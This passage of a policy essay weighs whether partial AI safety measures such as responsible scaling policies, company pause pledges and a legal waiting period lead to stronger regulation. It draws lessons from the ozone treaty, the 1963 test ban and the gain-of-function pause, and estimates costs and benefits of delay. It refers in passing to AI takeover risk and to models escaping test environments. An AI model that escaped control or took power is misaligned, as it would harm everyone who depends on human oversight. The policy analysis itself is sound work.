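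The most common worry is that partial measures give false reassurance. People who think a problem is under control stop pressing for a solution, and a company can point to its safety policy when someone asks why it hasn't stopped developing AI. Partial measures also use up effort and political will. Campaigners who spend three years on a disclosure law can't spend that time on a treaty, and a politician who has already voted for one AI bill may feel no need to vote for another.

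### The dispute over company commitments

Since 2023, when Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy, people have argued about whether partial measures lead to stronger ones or take their place. The policy committed the company to have certain safeguards in place before its models reached given levels of capability, and to pause if it couldn't. Karnofsky had developed the idea with METR.

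In *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023), Karnofsky wrote that the world would pause AI development immediately if it were up to him, and he put the chance of misaligned AI ending up in control above 10% on the current path. But he didn't think enough people agreed. Some thought the danger was remote, some expected companies to solve the problems in time, and others cared more about staying ahead of China. He hoped all of them could accept a pause that would happen only if models turned out to be dangerous. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

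He was less sure about partial pauses imposed by governments, and his two examples show that his view depended heavily on what would follow. He thought that an American law against larger training runs, with broad public support, would probably be good even with weak enforcement at first and no restrictions on chips or algorithms, because it would signal to the world that the threat was serious. He thought a similar pause by executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to cancel it. The direct effects of the two pauses might be much the same for the first year or two.

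Paul Christiano supported the company policies for a similar reason. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023), he argued that they made effective regulation more likely, and said he would have had significant reservations about them if he had thought the opposite. He also estimated that very good policies could cut the risk perhaps tenfold, but explained in the comments that he was imagining international regulation as well. One commenter at first doubted that even this could achieve much, but later guessed that strong regulation would reduce the risk by a factor of about 1.25. If the risk starts at 50%, Christiano's estimate brings it down to 5% and the commenter's to 40%.

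Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, thought the policies were already doing harm. He and his co-author, Gabe, complained that people they lobbied kept telling them there was no need to stop, because there was an acceptable way to go on building larger models. They said Amodei had used Anthropic's policy to make a moratorium look like the most extreme version of an extreme position. They also said that safety researchers who publicly praised the policies but privately wanted a halt were lying.

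A reader replied that it isn't dishonest to campaign for a second-best policy. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it has a better chance. This seems to me a good answer to the accusation of lying.

It is a weaker answer to the complaint about effects, because a successful campaign for $15 may settle the question for a decade. Karnofsky also responded to this concern, arguing that governments would treat the companies' promises as a minimum if there was strong political support for regulation, and that the promises would be better than nothing if there wasn't. His argument works only if the promises don't weaken that support, and Leahy and Gabe said they were weakening it.

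### How the commitments have fared

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies similar to Anthropic's within months, and eleven companies had followed Anthropic by March 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI. Williams and Freund also describe the policies as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's rules. Anthropic's policy wasn't the only influence, since governments were also pressing companies for such documents, notably at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Still, Christiano's prediction that voluntary policies would help advance regulation seems right for laws that require companies to publish their plans.

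The policy also changed what Anthropic did. Karnofsky believes the company would not otherwise have made its models so resistant to users who try to get help with chemical and biological weapons. Many busy teams with other priorities had to cooperate, and because of the written commitment, they all knew the work had to happen. He is uncertain whether this was worth the effort.

Anthropic (2026) had also expected that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but this hope failed. The company often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials took so much time that stronger models were out before the trials ended.

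Promises to pause have been kept least well. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. The institute wants companies to stop, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that its reviewers include several prominent critics of the industry. But Anthropic openly admits its change, and other evidence supports the finding. When OpenAI revised its commitments in 2025, it dropped a requirement to test versions of its models that had received extra training, as Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, complained on X (Fortune, 2025). The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a consistent pattern of companies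 failing to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model.

Competition hasn't brought every company up to the level of the best, either. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calculated that a company would score 75% if it copied the strongest existing practice on every point of risk governance, but the median company scored 20%.

Karnofsky thinks the pause commitment was a mistake. Some of the safeguards it would soon have required, such as protection against the most capable states, were impossible for one company to achieve in the time available. This gave staff a reason to conclude that a model was below the threshold, regardless of the test results. Removing the threat of a pause should make it easier for them to be honest about the risk. But a policy that makes companies honest about a danger while letting them carry on does less to reduce it than its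 supporters promised in 2023.

Critics also had a point about reassurance. Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals, and even early versions of the policy had an escape clause. But a commenter under his post recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy was binding. Another says that people chose careers because they believed it. If these accounts are right, the policy reassured people with a commitment that Anthropic was always free to abandon, and they will have less reason to trust its next promise.

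The commenter who recalls the talk of the mast also estimates that about 60% of the safety field's talent and money went into testing models and writing conditional commitments, when it could have gone into campaigning for direct limits on computing power. Staff at METR dispute how much talent their organisation took from other work. One person who had defended the policies in 2023 conceded that this commenter's view had held up better. Karnofsky draws nearly the opposite lesson, because he thinks governments' lack of interest in even a conditional slowdown is worse news for people who wanted an immediate one. Both strategies faced the same unfavourable politics, so the failure of one doesn't show that the other would have succeeded.

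The commitments may have reassured people enough to delay stronger measures by a year or two, but the reassurance didn't last. By the end of 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had asked for the tools to slow development, and Congress had three serious bills before it.

### A costly pause as an alarm

A company that stops on its own might also change other people's minds about the danger. Anyone can say that AI is dangerous, but a company that gives up billions of dollars over it presumably means what it says.

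Suppose outsiders think there is a 10% chance that a company's next model is seriously dangerous. They expect the company would stop for a long time in 60% of cases where the model was dangerous, and in only 5% of cases where it wasn't. If the company stops, they should raise their estimate to 57%. A warning is much weaker evidence. If they expect the company to issue one in 90% of dangerous cases and in half of the safe ones, a warning should raise their estimate only to 17%.

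A pause is also a weaker signal if something else could explain it. If outsiders suspect that a chip shortage or a late project would have made the company pause in 30% of the safe cases, the pause raises their estimate only to 18%. A pause therefore works best as an alarm if the company publishes what frightened it, in enough detail for other experts to check.

Williams and Freund think a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal and might have spurred action. They doubt that a report admitting unacceptable risk would get the same reaction if the company released the model anyway. But they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

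Karnofsky didn't expect a pause to succeed in raising the alarm in the politics of early 2026. He thought it would "simply make us look deluded and over-alarmist", while rivals found it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He also argued that the leader of a race can most credibly propose a draw, so a company that falls behind loses influence over any later agreement. He could imagine circumstances in which a pause would be right but didn't want to commit to them in advance.

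Events in the autumn were a small test of whether partial measures lead to stronger ones. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that in February the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. OpenAI then suspended training of its most powerful models in September, and Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run in November. The day Anthropic announced this, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published an essay proposing shared safety standards and limits on how intelligent AI may become, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

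Nobody called either company deluded for long, and their rivals did not obviously rush ahead, which counts against Karnofsky's prediction. But the delays were short and the companies gave up little, so they are weak evidence of how people would respond to a year-long pause. OpenAI's delay followed a specific incident that outsiders could understand, while Anthropic said no incident had prompted its own. Publishing an essay is also not the same as pausing, and so far the response to these alarms has mostly been more proposals.

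### The Montreal Protocol

The best-known partial measure that was later strengthened is the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community agreed in Montreal to freeze their use of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and then halve it by about 1999. Developing countries had ten more years. The US had wanted eventual cuts of up to 95%, so the treaty was a compromise.

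Governments soon tightened the Montreal Protocol. In London in 1990, they agreed to end the use of the CFCs it covered by 2000 and created a fund to help poorer countries switch to substitutes. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. Later amendments added other chemicals. Every UN member state has joined the protocol.

Slaper and colleagues (1996, *Nature*) estimated how successive versions of the Montreal Protocol would affect skin cancer rates in the US and north-western Europe. With no limits, rates would have risen as much as fourfold by 2100. Under the original 1987 terms, they would have doubled by then and kept climbing. Under the Copenhagen terms, they would peak around 2060 at about 10% above the normal rate. So the original treaty did a good deal by itself, but only the revisions stopped the damage from growing. Scientists working for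 the United Nations now expect the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

How much credit the Montreal Protocol deserves depends on what countries would have done without it. Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which CFC use kept growing by 3% a year, and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would be gone by 2065. But countries would probably have acted as the damage became obvious. The economists Murdoch and Sandler (1997) argued that the early cuts were largely ones that countries would have made anyway, out of self-interest.

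The timing suggests that new evidence drove much of the tightening. British scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, but research firmly linked it to CFCs only after governments had signed the treaty. In March 1988 DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced that it would stop making them. The treaty gave governments a quick way to act on the evidence. It required them to review the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that. A two-thirds majority could tighten the limits on listed chemicals for everyone without a new round of ratifications. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, stressed this flexibility in his book *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991).

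An earlier partial measure on the same chemicals had almost the opposite result. In 1978 the US banned CFCs in most spray cans. Public interest then faded, the government shelved its plans for wider limits, and DuPont cut back its search for substitutes. CFC use in refrigerators, foam and electronics kept growing. The issue revived only after the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of new regulation.

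### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

In August 1963 the US, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Parents had been worried for years about radioactive fallout, which was turning up in milk and children's teeth. The three governments had also wanted to ban underground tests, but couldn't agree on the number of inspections. The Soviet Union had offered up to three a year, and the US wanted at least seven.

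The treaty worked well against fallout. According to the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation, the average person's yearly dose from fallout peaked in 1963 and had dropped by about 95% by 2000. Radioactive decay explains part of the decline, and France and China, which hadn't signed, carried out more than sixty further atmospheric tests. But the superpowers had tested at a record rate in 1962, so there would probably have been much more fallout without the treaty.

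The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did almost nothing to slow the arms race. The US carried out roughly two-thirds of all its nuclear tests after 1963, nearly all of them underground. These tests replaced nearly all of the testing that the treaty stopped, but they produced little of the fallout.

Part of this was a concession made to get the treaty ratified. American military leaders supported the treaty on condition that the government pursued a vigorous programme of underground tests, kept the weapons laboratories strong and stayed ready to resume testing in the atmosphere. President Kennedy agreed, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. So winning approval for the partial ban also strengthened the underground testing programme, which a full ban would have ended.

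In the preamble to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, the three original members promised to seek an end to all nuclear tests. A treaty banning all tests did not open for signature until 1996. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and it has never entered into force. The 1963 treaty had no schedule for review, and each of the original members could veto any amendment. When other countries called a conference in 1991 to turn it into a full ban, the US and Britain opposed the change and it was not adopted.

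The historian Paul Boyer, in "From Activism to Apathy" (1984), describes how quickly Americans lost interest in nuclear weapons after 1963. He partly blames the partial test ban treaty signed that year for creating an illusion that the danger had passed, but he also points to the Vietnam War and other causes. Glenn Seaborg, who headed the US Atomic Energy Commission at the time, later regarded the failure to get a full ban as a tragedy. His regret doesn't show that the partial treaty caused the failure, since talks on a full ban had already stalled over inspections. A better argument that the treaty took the place of a full ban is that, without it, continued fallout would have kept up the pressure until one side gave way.

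The partial test ban did show that the superpowers could make an agreement and keep it. They went on to negotiate the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and, later, limits on missiles. The partial ban may therefore have held back a full test ban while helping other kinds of arms control.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread. It asked researchers who already had funding to pause voluntarily. The pause didn't cover private or foreign research, and was meant to last until the government had a policy for deciding which experiments to fund.

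The National Institutes of Health first put 21 projects on hold, then let ten of them continue. The other eleven waited until December 2017, when the government ended the pause and introduced a special review for experiments that could create a potential pandemic virus.

Nobody has measured how much the pause reduced the risk, and experts disagreed greatly about how much risk there was. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby (2014) estimated that each laboratory doing such work on a dangerous flu virus had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance a year of starting a global outbreak. Ron Fouchier, who did some of the disputed experiments, put the chance in his own laboratory at less than once in 33 billion years. If each of the eleven projects counts as one laboratory, a delay of about three years avoided a roughly 0.3% to 3% chance of a global outbreak by the first estimate, and at most about a one in a billion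 chance by Fouchier's. Some of that danger was only postponed, because the government later allowed two of the flu projects to resume.

The review that replaced the pause was narrow and examined only a handful of projects in its first five years. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised it for not making clear which experiments officials should send for review.

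Stronger rules came eventually. The government issued a broader policy in 2024, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to funding for dangerous experiments. By then a pandemic had killed millions, and many Americans believed it had started in a laboratory. The first pause left some definitions and a review system to build on, but the pandemic probably contributed far more to the later restrictions.

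### What seems to separate the cases

| | Montreal Protocol | Partial Test Ban | Gain-of-function pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | at least every four years, with easy tightening | none, and three countries had a veto | ended once a new policy was ready |
| Measurable harm | yes, from satellites and ground stations | yes for fallout, less so for the arms race | no, estimates differed by a factor of millions |
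| Substitutes | safer chemicals | underground tests | few for the disputed experiments |
| Public pressure afterwards | stayed high | faded quickly | low until the pandemic |

Some AI laws have review built in. The European Commission can change the computing threshold in the AI Act without a new law. California officials must suggest updates to SB 53 every year, but the legislature has to vote on any change. Neither process automatically tightens the rules as models improve. The AI Futures Project's proposed limits on computing power would work more like the ozone treaty, because regulators would adjust them as they measured what models could do.

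Harm from AI is much harder to measure than a hole in the ozone layer. Anthropic's trouble with its thresholds resembles the dispute over flu experiments, in which each side could defend its own number. Cyberattacks, escapes from test environments and other incidents are easier to count, so rules based on them may be easier to tighten. But the number of incidents could fall while the risk of AI takeover rose.

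A substitute can help or hinder stronger measures, depending on whether it carries the same danger as what it replaces. Refrigerators with safer coolants work without harming the ozone layer. Underground nuclear tests gave generals what they wanted from atmospheric ones, so they had no reason to give up testing. Many customers would find today's AI models a tolerable substitute for next year's, but a company or government that wants to be first has no substitute for a more capable model.

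Rules that restrict only the release of models could work rather like the test ban. Customers would see fewer dangerous products and might worry less, while companies kept using stronger models for their own research. If customers worried less, much of the pressure to deal with the remaining danger would disappear. This is a reason to prefer rules that cover internal use, or at least make companies report on it.

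Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions are growing as the balance of power in Washington changes. But pressure from elections and open letters could fade as quickly as it did in 1963, and a frightening accident could revive it overnight. In all three histories, new evidence or a disaster played a large part in bringing about the stronger measures that did come. If AI follows the same pattern, a partial measure could help most by putting inspectors, definitions and legal powers in place beforehand. That preparation would be of little use if the first really persuasive accident is one that people can't recover from.

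Three cases can't show which of these conditions matters most. The ozone treaty met all four, so any of them could explain its success, and other cases might not fit the pattern. Some conditions are also easier to change than others. Nobody can make the risk of AI takeover as easy to measure as ozone, but legislators can write a review date into a bill, let a regulator tighten the limits without a new vote, and refuse to promise the industry something dangerous in return for its support.

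## Adding up the effects and comparing them with the costs

Delay, safeguards, rivals and politics all change the chance of disaster, so their effects can go into one sum. The result is the number of percentage points by which a measure lowers the risk:

**total effect = chance it lasts × [net delay × (fall in risk per month − risk added through rivals per month) + added safeguards] + political effects**

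A company can drop a promise and Congress can repeal a law, so the formula multiplies everything in the square brackets by the chance that the measure lasts. Political effects are outside the brackets because even a law that Congress soon repeals can make a stronger law more or less likely.

### The legal waiting period from start to finish

The table applies this sum to the 60- to 90-day waiting period that Amodei proposes, with low, middle and high values for each input. It assumes that Congress passes the waiting period without the other rules in his plan. The last two columns show the total effect, in percentage points, when one input takes its low or high value and the others keep their middle values.

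| Input | Low | Middle | High | Total if only this is low | Total if only this is high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law lasts | 30% | 60% | 90% | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Net delay | 0.5 months | 2 months | 4 months | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Fall in risk per month of delay | 0.2 points | 1 point | 3 points | 0 | 3.4 |
| Risk added through rivals per month of delay | 1 point | 0.25 points | 0 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
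| Added safeguards | 0 | 0.1 points | 0.5 points | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Political effects | −0.4 points | 0 | +1 point | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The law lowers the risk by about 1 percentage point when every input is at its middle value. It raises the risk by 0.5 points when every input is low and lowers the risk by 12 points when every input is high.

The delay figures have the best support. Lifland's median estimate of the delay to AI that fully automates AI research is two months, and four months is within his range for the later milestone. Half a month allows for a late start and for companies that improve their models in steps too small for the law to cover. The falls of 1 and 3 points a month are the rates calculated earlier from the AI Futures Project's estimates, and a fall of 0.2 points would fit the view that a year's work hardly affects the outcome.

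The other inputs are guesses. The middle value for rivals assumes that each month of delay shortens the US lead over China by half a month, and that each month of lost lead adds half a point of risk because the US has less time to slow down later. The value for safeguards is small because the table leaves out the mandatory testing that Amodei also proposes, and the waiting period alone would only give outsiders time to test a new model before it helps build the next one. The political values assume that a strong law would lower the risk by 20 points, and that the waiting period changes the law's chance of passing by between −2 and +5 percentage points.

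The result depends most on how much each month of delay reduces risk. Better evidence about what safety researchers can do in a month would therefore help more than better forecasts of the delay, although it is the hardest input to measure.

If the other inputs keep their middle values, a shorter delay or a lower chance that the law lasts shrinks the benefit but can't turn it into harm. The law does harm overall if a month of delay adds more risk through rivals than it removes through safety work. That happens if safety work removes less than 0.2 points of risk a month, or if rivals add more than about 1 point a month. The law would also do harm overall if it lowered the chance of a strong law by more than about five percentage points. So people who agree that the law would cause a two-month delay can still disagree about whether it would make the world safer.

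The middle estimate probably understates the average. If the three values of each input are equally likely and the inputs are independent, the average effect is 1.6 points. If the inputs all tend to be low or high together, the average is 4.2 points. Some inputs probably do move together. If AI greatly speeds up research, each wait causes more delay, and the danger is also closer, so each month is worth more. But the average then depends heavily on the high case, where the estimates are most speculative.

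These estimates don't factor in how likely Congress is to pass the law. A campaign that raises the chance of passage by one percentage point has an expected effect one hundredth as large as the law's.

### Negligible compared with what?

If each month of delay lowers the risk by 1 point, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining lowers it by about 0.1 points, because it causes a net delay of two or three days. Whether that is negligible depends on what it is compared with.

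Compared with the total risk, the effect of the delay is negligible. Christiano would put the chance of a takeover at about 50% if AI developers went as fast as they could. The delay would lower this to 49.9%, removing one part in 500 of the risk.

A measure that leaves almost all of the danger in place can still be worth far more than it costs. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) uses the value that US agencies put on an average American's life when they write safety rules, about $10 million. If a takeover would kill everyone, removing 0.1 percentage points of risk is worth $10,000 to each American, or about $3.4 trillion to the whole country. If rivals and errors in the estimate left only a hundredth of that effect, it would still be worth $34 billion. Anthropic hasn't said what the six weeks will cost, but it can keep selling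 its existing models in the meantime.

The most demanding comparison is with the best other use of the same effort. The 14-day waiting period, if Anthropic keeps it up, removes about 0.5 points at the same rate. If the company could do only one of the two, it should choose the waiting period. But it adopted both, so the waiting period being better doesn't count against the other measure.

Campaigners more often have to choose between measures. A 15% cap on the computing power used for capabilities research might cause a year of delay, while the legal waiting period might cause two months. If every month of delay is worth the same, campaigning for the cap is the better use of effort unless it is less than a sixth as likely to succeed as campaigning for the waiting period. This overstates the case for the cap, because a year's delay uses up much more of the lead over China and the later months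 may be worth less than the first.

Even if disaster were certain, postponing it by two and a half days would give the world's population about 55 million more years of life in total, which people would normally consider a lot. This counts against another argument Grace mentions for dismissing a delay, which is that people will probably just die a few years later anyway.

### What a delay costs people alive today

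If advanced AI goes well, it could cure diseases and perhaps slow or reverse ageing, so delaying it would mean more deaths. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day. That is roughly 60 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's approximately 8 billion people.

Suppose, generously, that AI would end all deaths on the day it arrived. A year's delay would then lead to the deaths of 0.75% of the people now alive. To save as many lives as are lost, the delay would have to lower the risk of human extinction by 0.75 percentage points. A month's delay would have to lower it by about 0.06 points.

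On this assumption, a waiting period that causes a two-month delay would lead to about ten million deaths. Given a 60% chance that the law lasts, it has to reduce extinction risk by 0.08 percentage points to break even. The middle estimate is that it reduces takeover risk by about 1 point, so if a takeover means extinction, the benefit is roughly twelve times the harm from the delay. Anthropic's six-week delay has to reduce extinction risk by only about 0.005 points to break even.

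The true number of lives lost to a delay is probably lower, because new treatments need trials and hospitals take time to adopt them. AI also saves these people only if it goes well, so if the chance of extinction is 50%, the reduction in risk needed for a year's delay to break even falls to about 0.4 percentage points. People would also keep existing models during a slowdown. Rodriguez thinks today's models alone could transform science and medicine, and Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that they could support years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped. Under a waiting period, doctors and drug companies could use each new model straight away, and only later models would be delayed.

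The calculation leaves out several things that matter:

- **Future generations.** People who aren't yet born lose very little if AI arrives a year later, but extinction would prevent their lives altogether. Counting them lowers the break-even, possibly to almost nothing.
- **Quality of life.** AI could make billions of people healthier and richer as well as keeping them alive. Counting this raises the break-even.
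- **Takeover without extinction.** AI systems could take power and leave many people alive. If a takeover would kill half of humanity on average, a year's delay has to remove 1.5 points of takeover risk to break even. But the survivors would lose control of their future, and a count of deaths gives that no weight.

Some philosophers think future generations matter so much that preventing extinction would justify almost any sacrifice by people now alive. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments can't base their policy on this view, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from their own citizens. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. The break-even calculation supports them, since a short delay can easily be worth its cost even when counting only people now alive.

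### Bostrom's model of when to launch

The break-even shows whether a particular delay is worth having. In his 2026 paper on timing, cited earlier on late pauses, Bostrom tries to work out how long a delay would be best for people now alive. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, they stay as healthy as 20-year-olds in rich countries and live about 1,400 more years on average, mostly dying in accidents. If x is the chance that a launch kills everyone, launching gives people more expected years when:

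**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. The 97% limit depends on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year.

Governments don't have to choose between now and never, so Bostrom's next model lets them wait while researchers make AI safer. The best delay is:

**t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]**

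Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, and r is how quickly safety work reduces it. m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. The table gives some results.

| Yearly fall in the risk from AI | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no delay | no delay | no delay | 14.3 years |
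| 10% | no delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The risk falls each year by a percentage of its current level, so at a rate of 10%, a risk of 50% drops to 45% after a year. Waiting achieves little if safety work is very slow, and soon becomes unnecessary if the work is very fast. Delays are longest when the work moves at a moderate speed and the risk is high.

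One of Bostrom's simplifications overstates how many people would die during a short delay. He turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5% a year. But his figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies only about 0.75%, because most people alive today are far from old age. Putting 0.75% into his formula raises the best delay for a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress from eight months to about eleven years. Eleven years is too long, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but the right answer is clearly much more than eight months.

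Even at 2.5% a year, a month of delay loses only about 0.2 points. The middle estimate of the benefit, 1 point a month, is well above that. The low estimate, 0.2 points, is close to break-even and falls short once the risk from rivals is included.

Bostrom then adds further assumptions. Caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the best delay, and disliking gambles lengthens it somewhat. Expecting a much better life after superintelligence shortens it. In a version with all three, someone who faces a 50% risk of extinction that shrinks by a tenth each year should wait 8.4 years and launch when the risk has fallen to about 21%.

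The best launch date also differs between people. Someone with terminal cancer loses far more from a year's delay than a healthy 20-year-old. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore set an earlier date. This is a serious moral objection to long pauses, but a weaker one to a two-month delay.

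Waiting would do less harm if better medicine came from other sources. Bostrom says that if people became confident that deaths from ageing would fall by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would do no more harm than a wait of less than ten years does now. He doesn't estimate how likely this is. Existing AI models might help bring it about, in which case a slowdown that left them in use would do less harm as time went on.

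Replying to comments on the paper, Bostrom wrote that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the correct approach. His 2003 paper showed that very long delays can be worthwhile in theory if one counts everyone who might ever live. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) finds that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept higher risks. The choice of whose lives to count can therefore matter more than any forecast about AI.

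### Jones on growth, risk and spending

In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), which he summarises in his later paper, Jones asked how much risk people should accept in return for faster economic growth. He supposed that AI could raise growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone.

The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, as a simple calculation with Jones's later figures shows. He values an average American's remaining 40 years of life at about 180 times annual consumption, or 4.5 times for each year. Suppose AI would immediately make everyone a hundred times richer. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, people should accept a risk of death of up to about 50%. Under the assumption in Jones's 2025 paper, where extra money loses its value faster, they should accept only about 18%, and no amount of money would justify a higher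 risk.

But if AI also doubled people's remaining years, the 18% would rise to 59%. That fits Jones's finding that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality, and brings his approach close to Bostrom's.

But a government deciding on a short delay is choosing between AI now and AI slightly later. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) adds the option of pausing to do safety work, and also some economic growth without advanced AI. Both additions weaken the case for accepting a high risk. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* calls the assumption that society can decide collectively about AI "a big if". When companies and countries are competing, nobody can choose the best level of risk for everyone.

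#### The economic cost of two months

Jones's figures also allow a rough estimate of what the waiting period costs. If AI would raise growth from 2% to 10% a year, a two-month delay leaves people about 1.3% poorer every year after that. Over 40 years, they lose about half a year's consumption. If a life is valued at 180 years' consumption, that loss is equivalent to a 0.3-percentage-point increase in the risk of death.

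The lives lost in those two months add about 0.1 points, so the total cost is around 0.4 points. If the law lasts, the middle estimate of its benefit is 1.6 points. That is still about four times the cost, but the margin is much smaller than when only deaths were counted. With both costs included, the law must reduce risk by about 0.4 points a month to break even, up from 0.2.

#### How much to spend

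In the 2025 paper, Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks what share of its income a country should spend on making it safer. He compares the danger with Covid-19. The US gave up nearly 4% of its GDP during the pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

Jones's main example starts with a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones concludes that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years. Across ten million simulations with other assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP. In a third of them it is zero, mostly because the risk is very low or spending does little to reduce it.

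The 15.8% figure doesn't fit the paper's own value of life, $10 million. With GDP of $85,000 per person, ten years of spending at that rate would cost about $134,000 a person and lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only $33,000. The equation seems to compare the benefit with one year of spending instead of ten. The case for heavy spending is much better if the risk is higher. With a starting risk of 10%, the first $85,000 spent per person would lower the risk by 2.5 percentage points, which is worth $250,000. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is.

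Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model. They find that people should be willing to give up at least 10% of their consumption every year to avoid the danger, even if its probability is only around 1%, as the AI researcher Yann LeCun believes. But that figure is for removing the danger completely, which no one is offering to do. A measure that removes a tenth of it is worth much less.

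Jones's method still helps with partial measures, because it puts a dollar value on their effects. At $10 million a life, each hundredth of a percentage point of risk reduction is worth $1,000 to an average American. Even the lowest estimate for SB 53, 0.02 points, would be worth $2,000 a person, far more than companies are likely to spend on writing reports. Governments use the same value of life for road safety and clean air, so someone who finds that result absurd has reason to doubt the estimate of SB 53's effect.

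### The powers needed to enforce a pause

Many opponents of a pause worry about liberty as much as about lost cures. To stop AI development everywhere, governments would have to know who owns advanced chips and what those chips are running. As AI spreads through the economy, this could require more surveillance and coercion than the controls on nuclear weapons do. Governments might keep these powers after the danger had passed, or use the pause to protect established interests instead of making AI safer. Some opponents accept that a short pause of known length might help if it had no other costs, but they don't expect a real pause to meet those conditions.

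Bostrom also warns that enforcing a pause could push the world in a more totalitarian direction, and that a temporary halt could become a permanent ban. An exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, with less public oversight. He looks more favorably on a leading company using some of its lead to work on safety, because this needs no new state powers and the delay ends by itself when a competitor catches up. Anthropic's recent steps share these features, which also explain why the steps achieve so little.

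The same loss of liberty offsets a larger share of the benefit of a small measure than of a large one. Suppose that a lasting tyranny would be half as bad as extinction, and that enforcing some measure adds a 2% chance of one. That does as much harm as adding 1 percentage point of extinction risk, which is enough to cancel the middle estimate of the waiting period's benefit. But it would cancel only a small part of the benefit of a verified international slowdown, which Lifland estimates is 27 points better than domestic regulation. A measure with a small benefit is therefore worth having only if governments can enforce it lightly. A waiting period probably qualifies, because it needs inspectors at only a handful of companies, and the chance of that leading to tyranny seems far below 2%.

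In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, so they look for measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be small. Such a measure should affect only the riskiest AI development, let existing AI spread quickly, and have little downside if automated AI research never takes off. It also shouldn't put careful companies or countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that is easy to misuse.

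The waiting period does well on most of these points, since it places no demands on customers and does little harm unless AI greatly speeds up research. But it would bind American companies and not Chinese ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Congress could reduce the second problem by setting a maximum wait and making it the same for every company, so that officials couldn't favour one over another.
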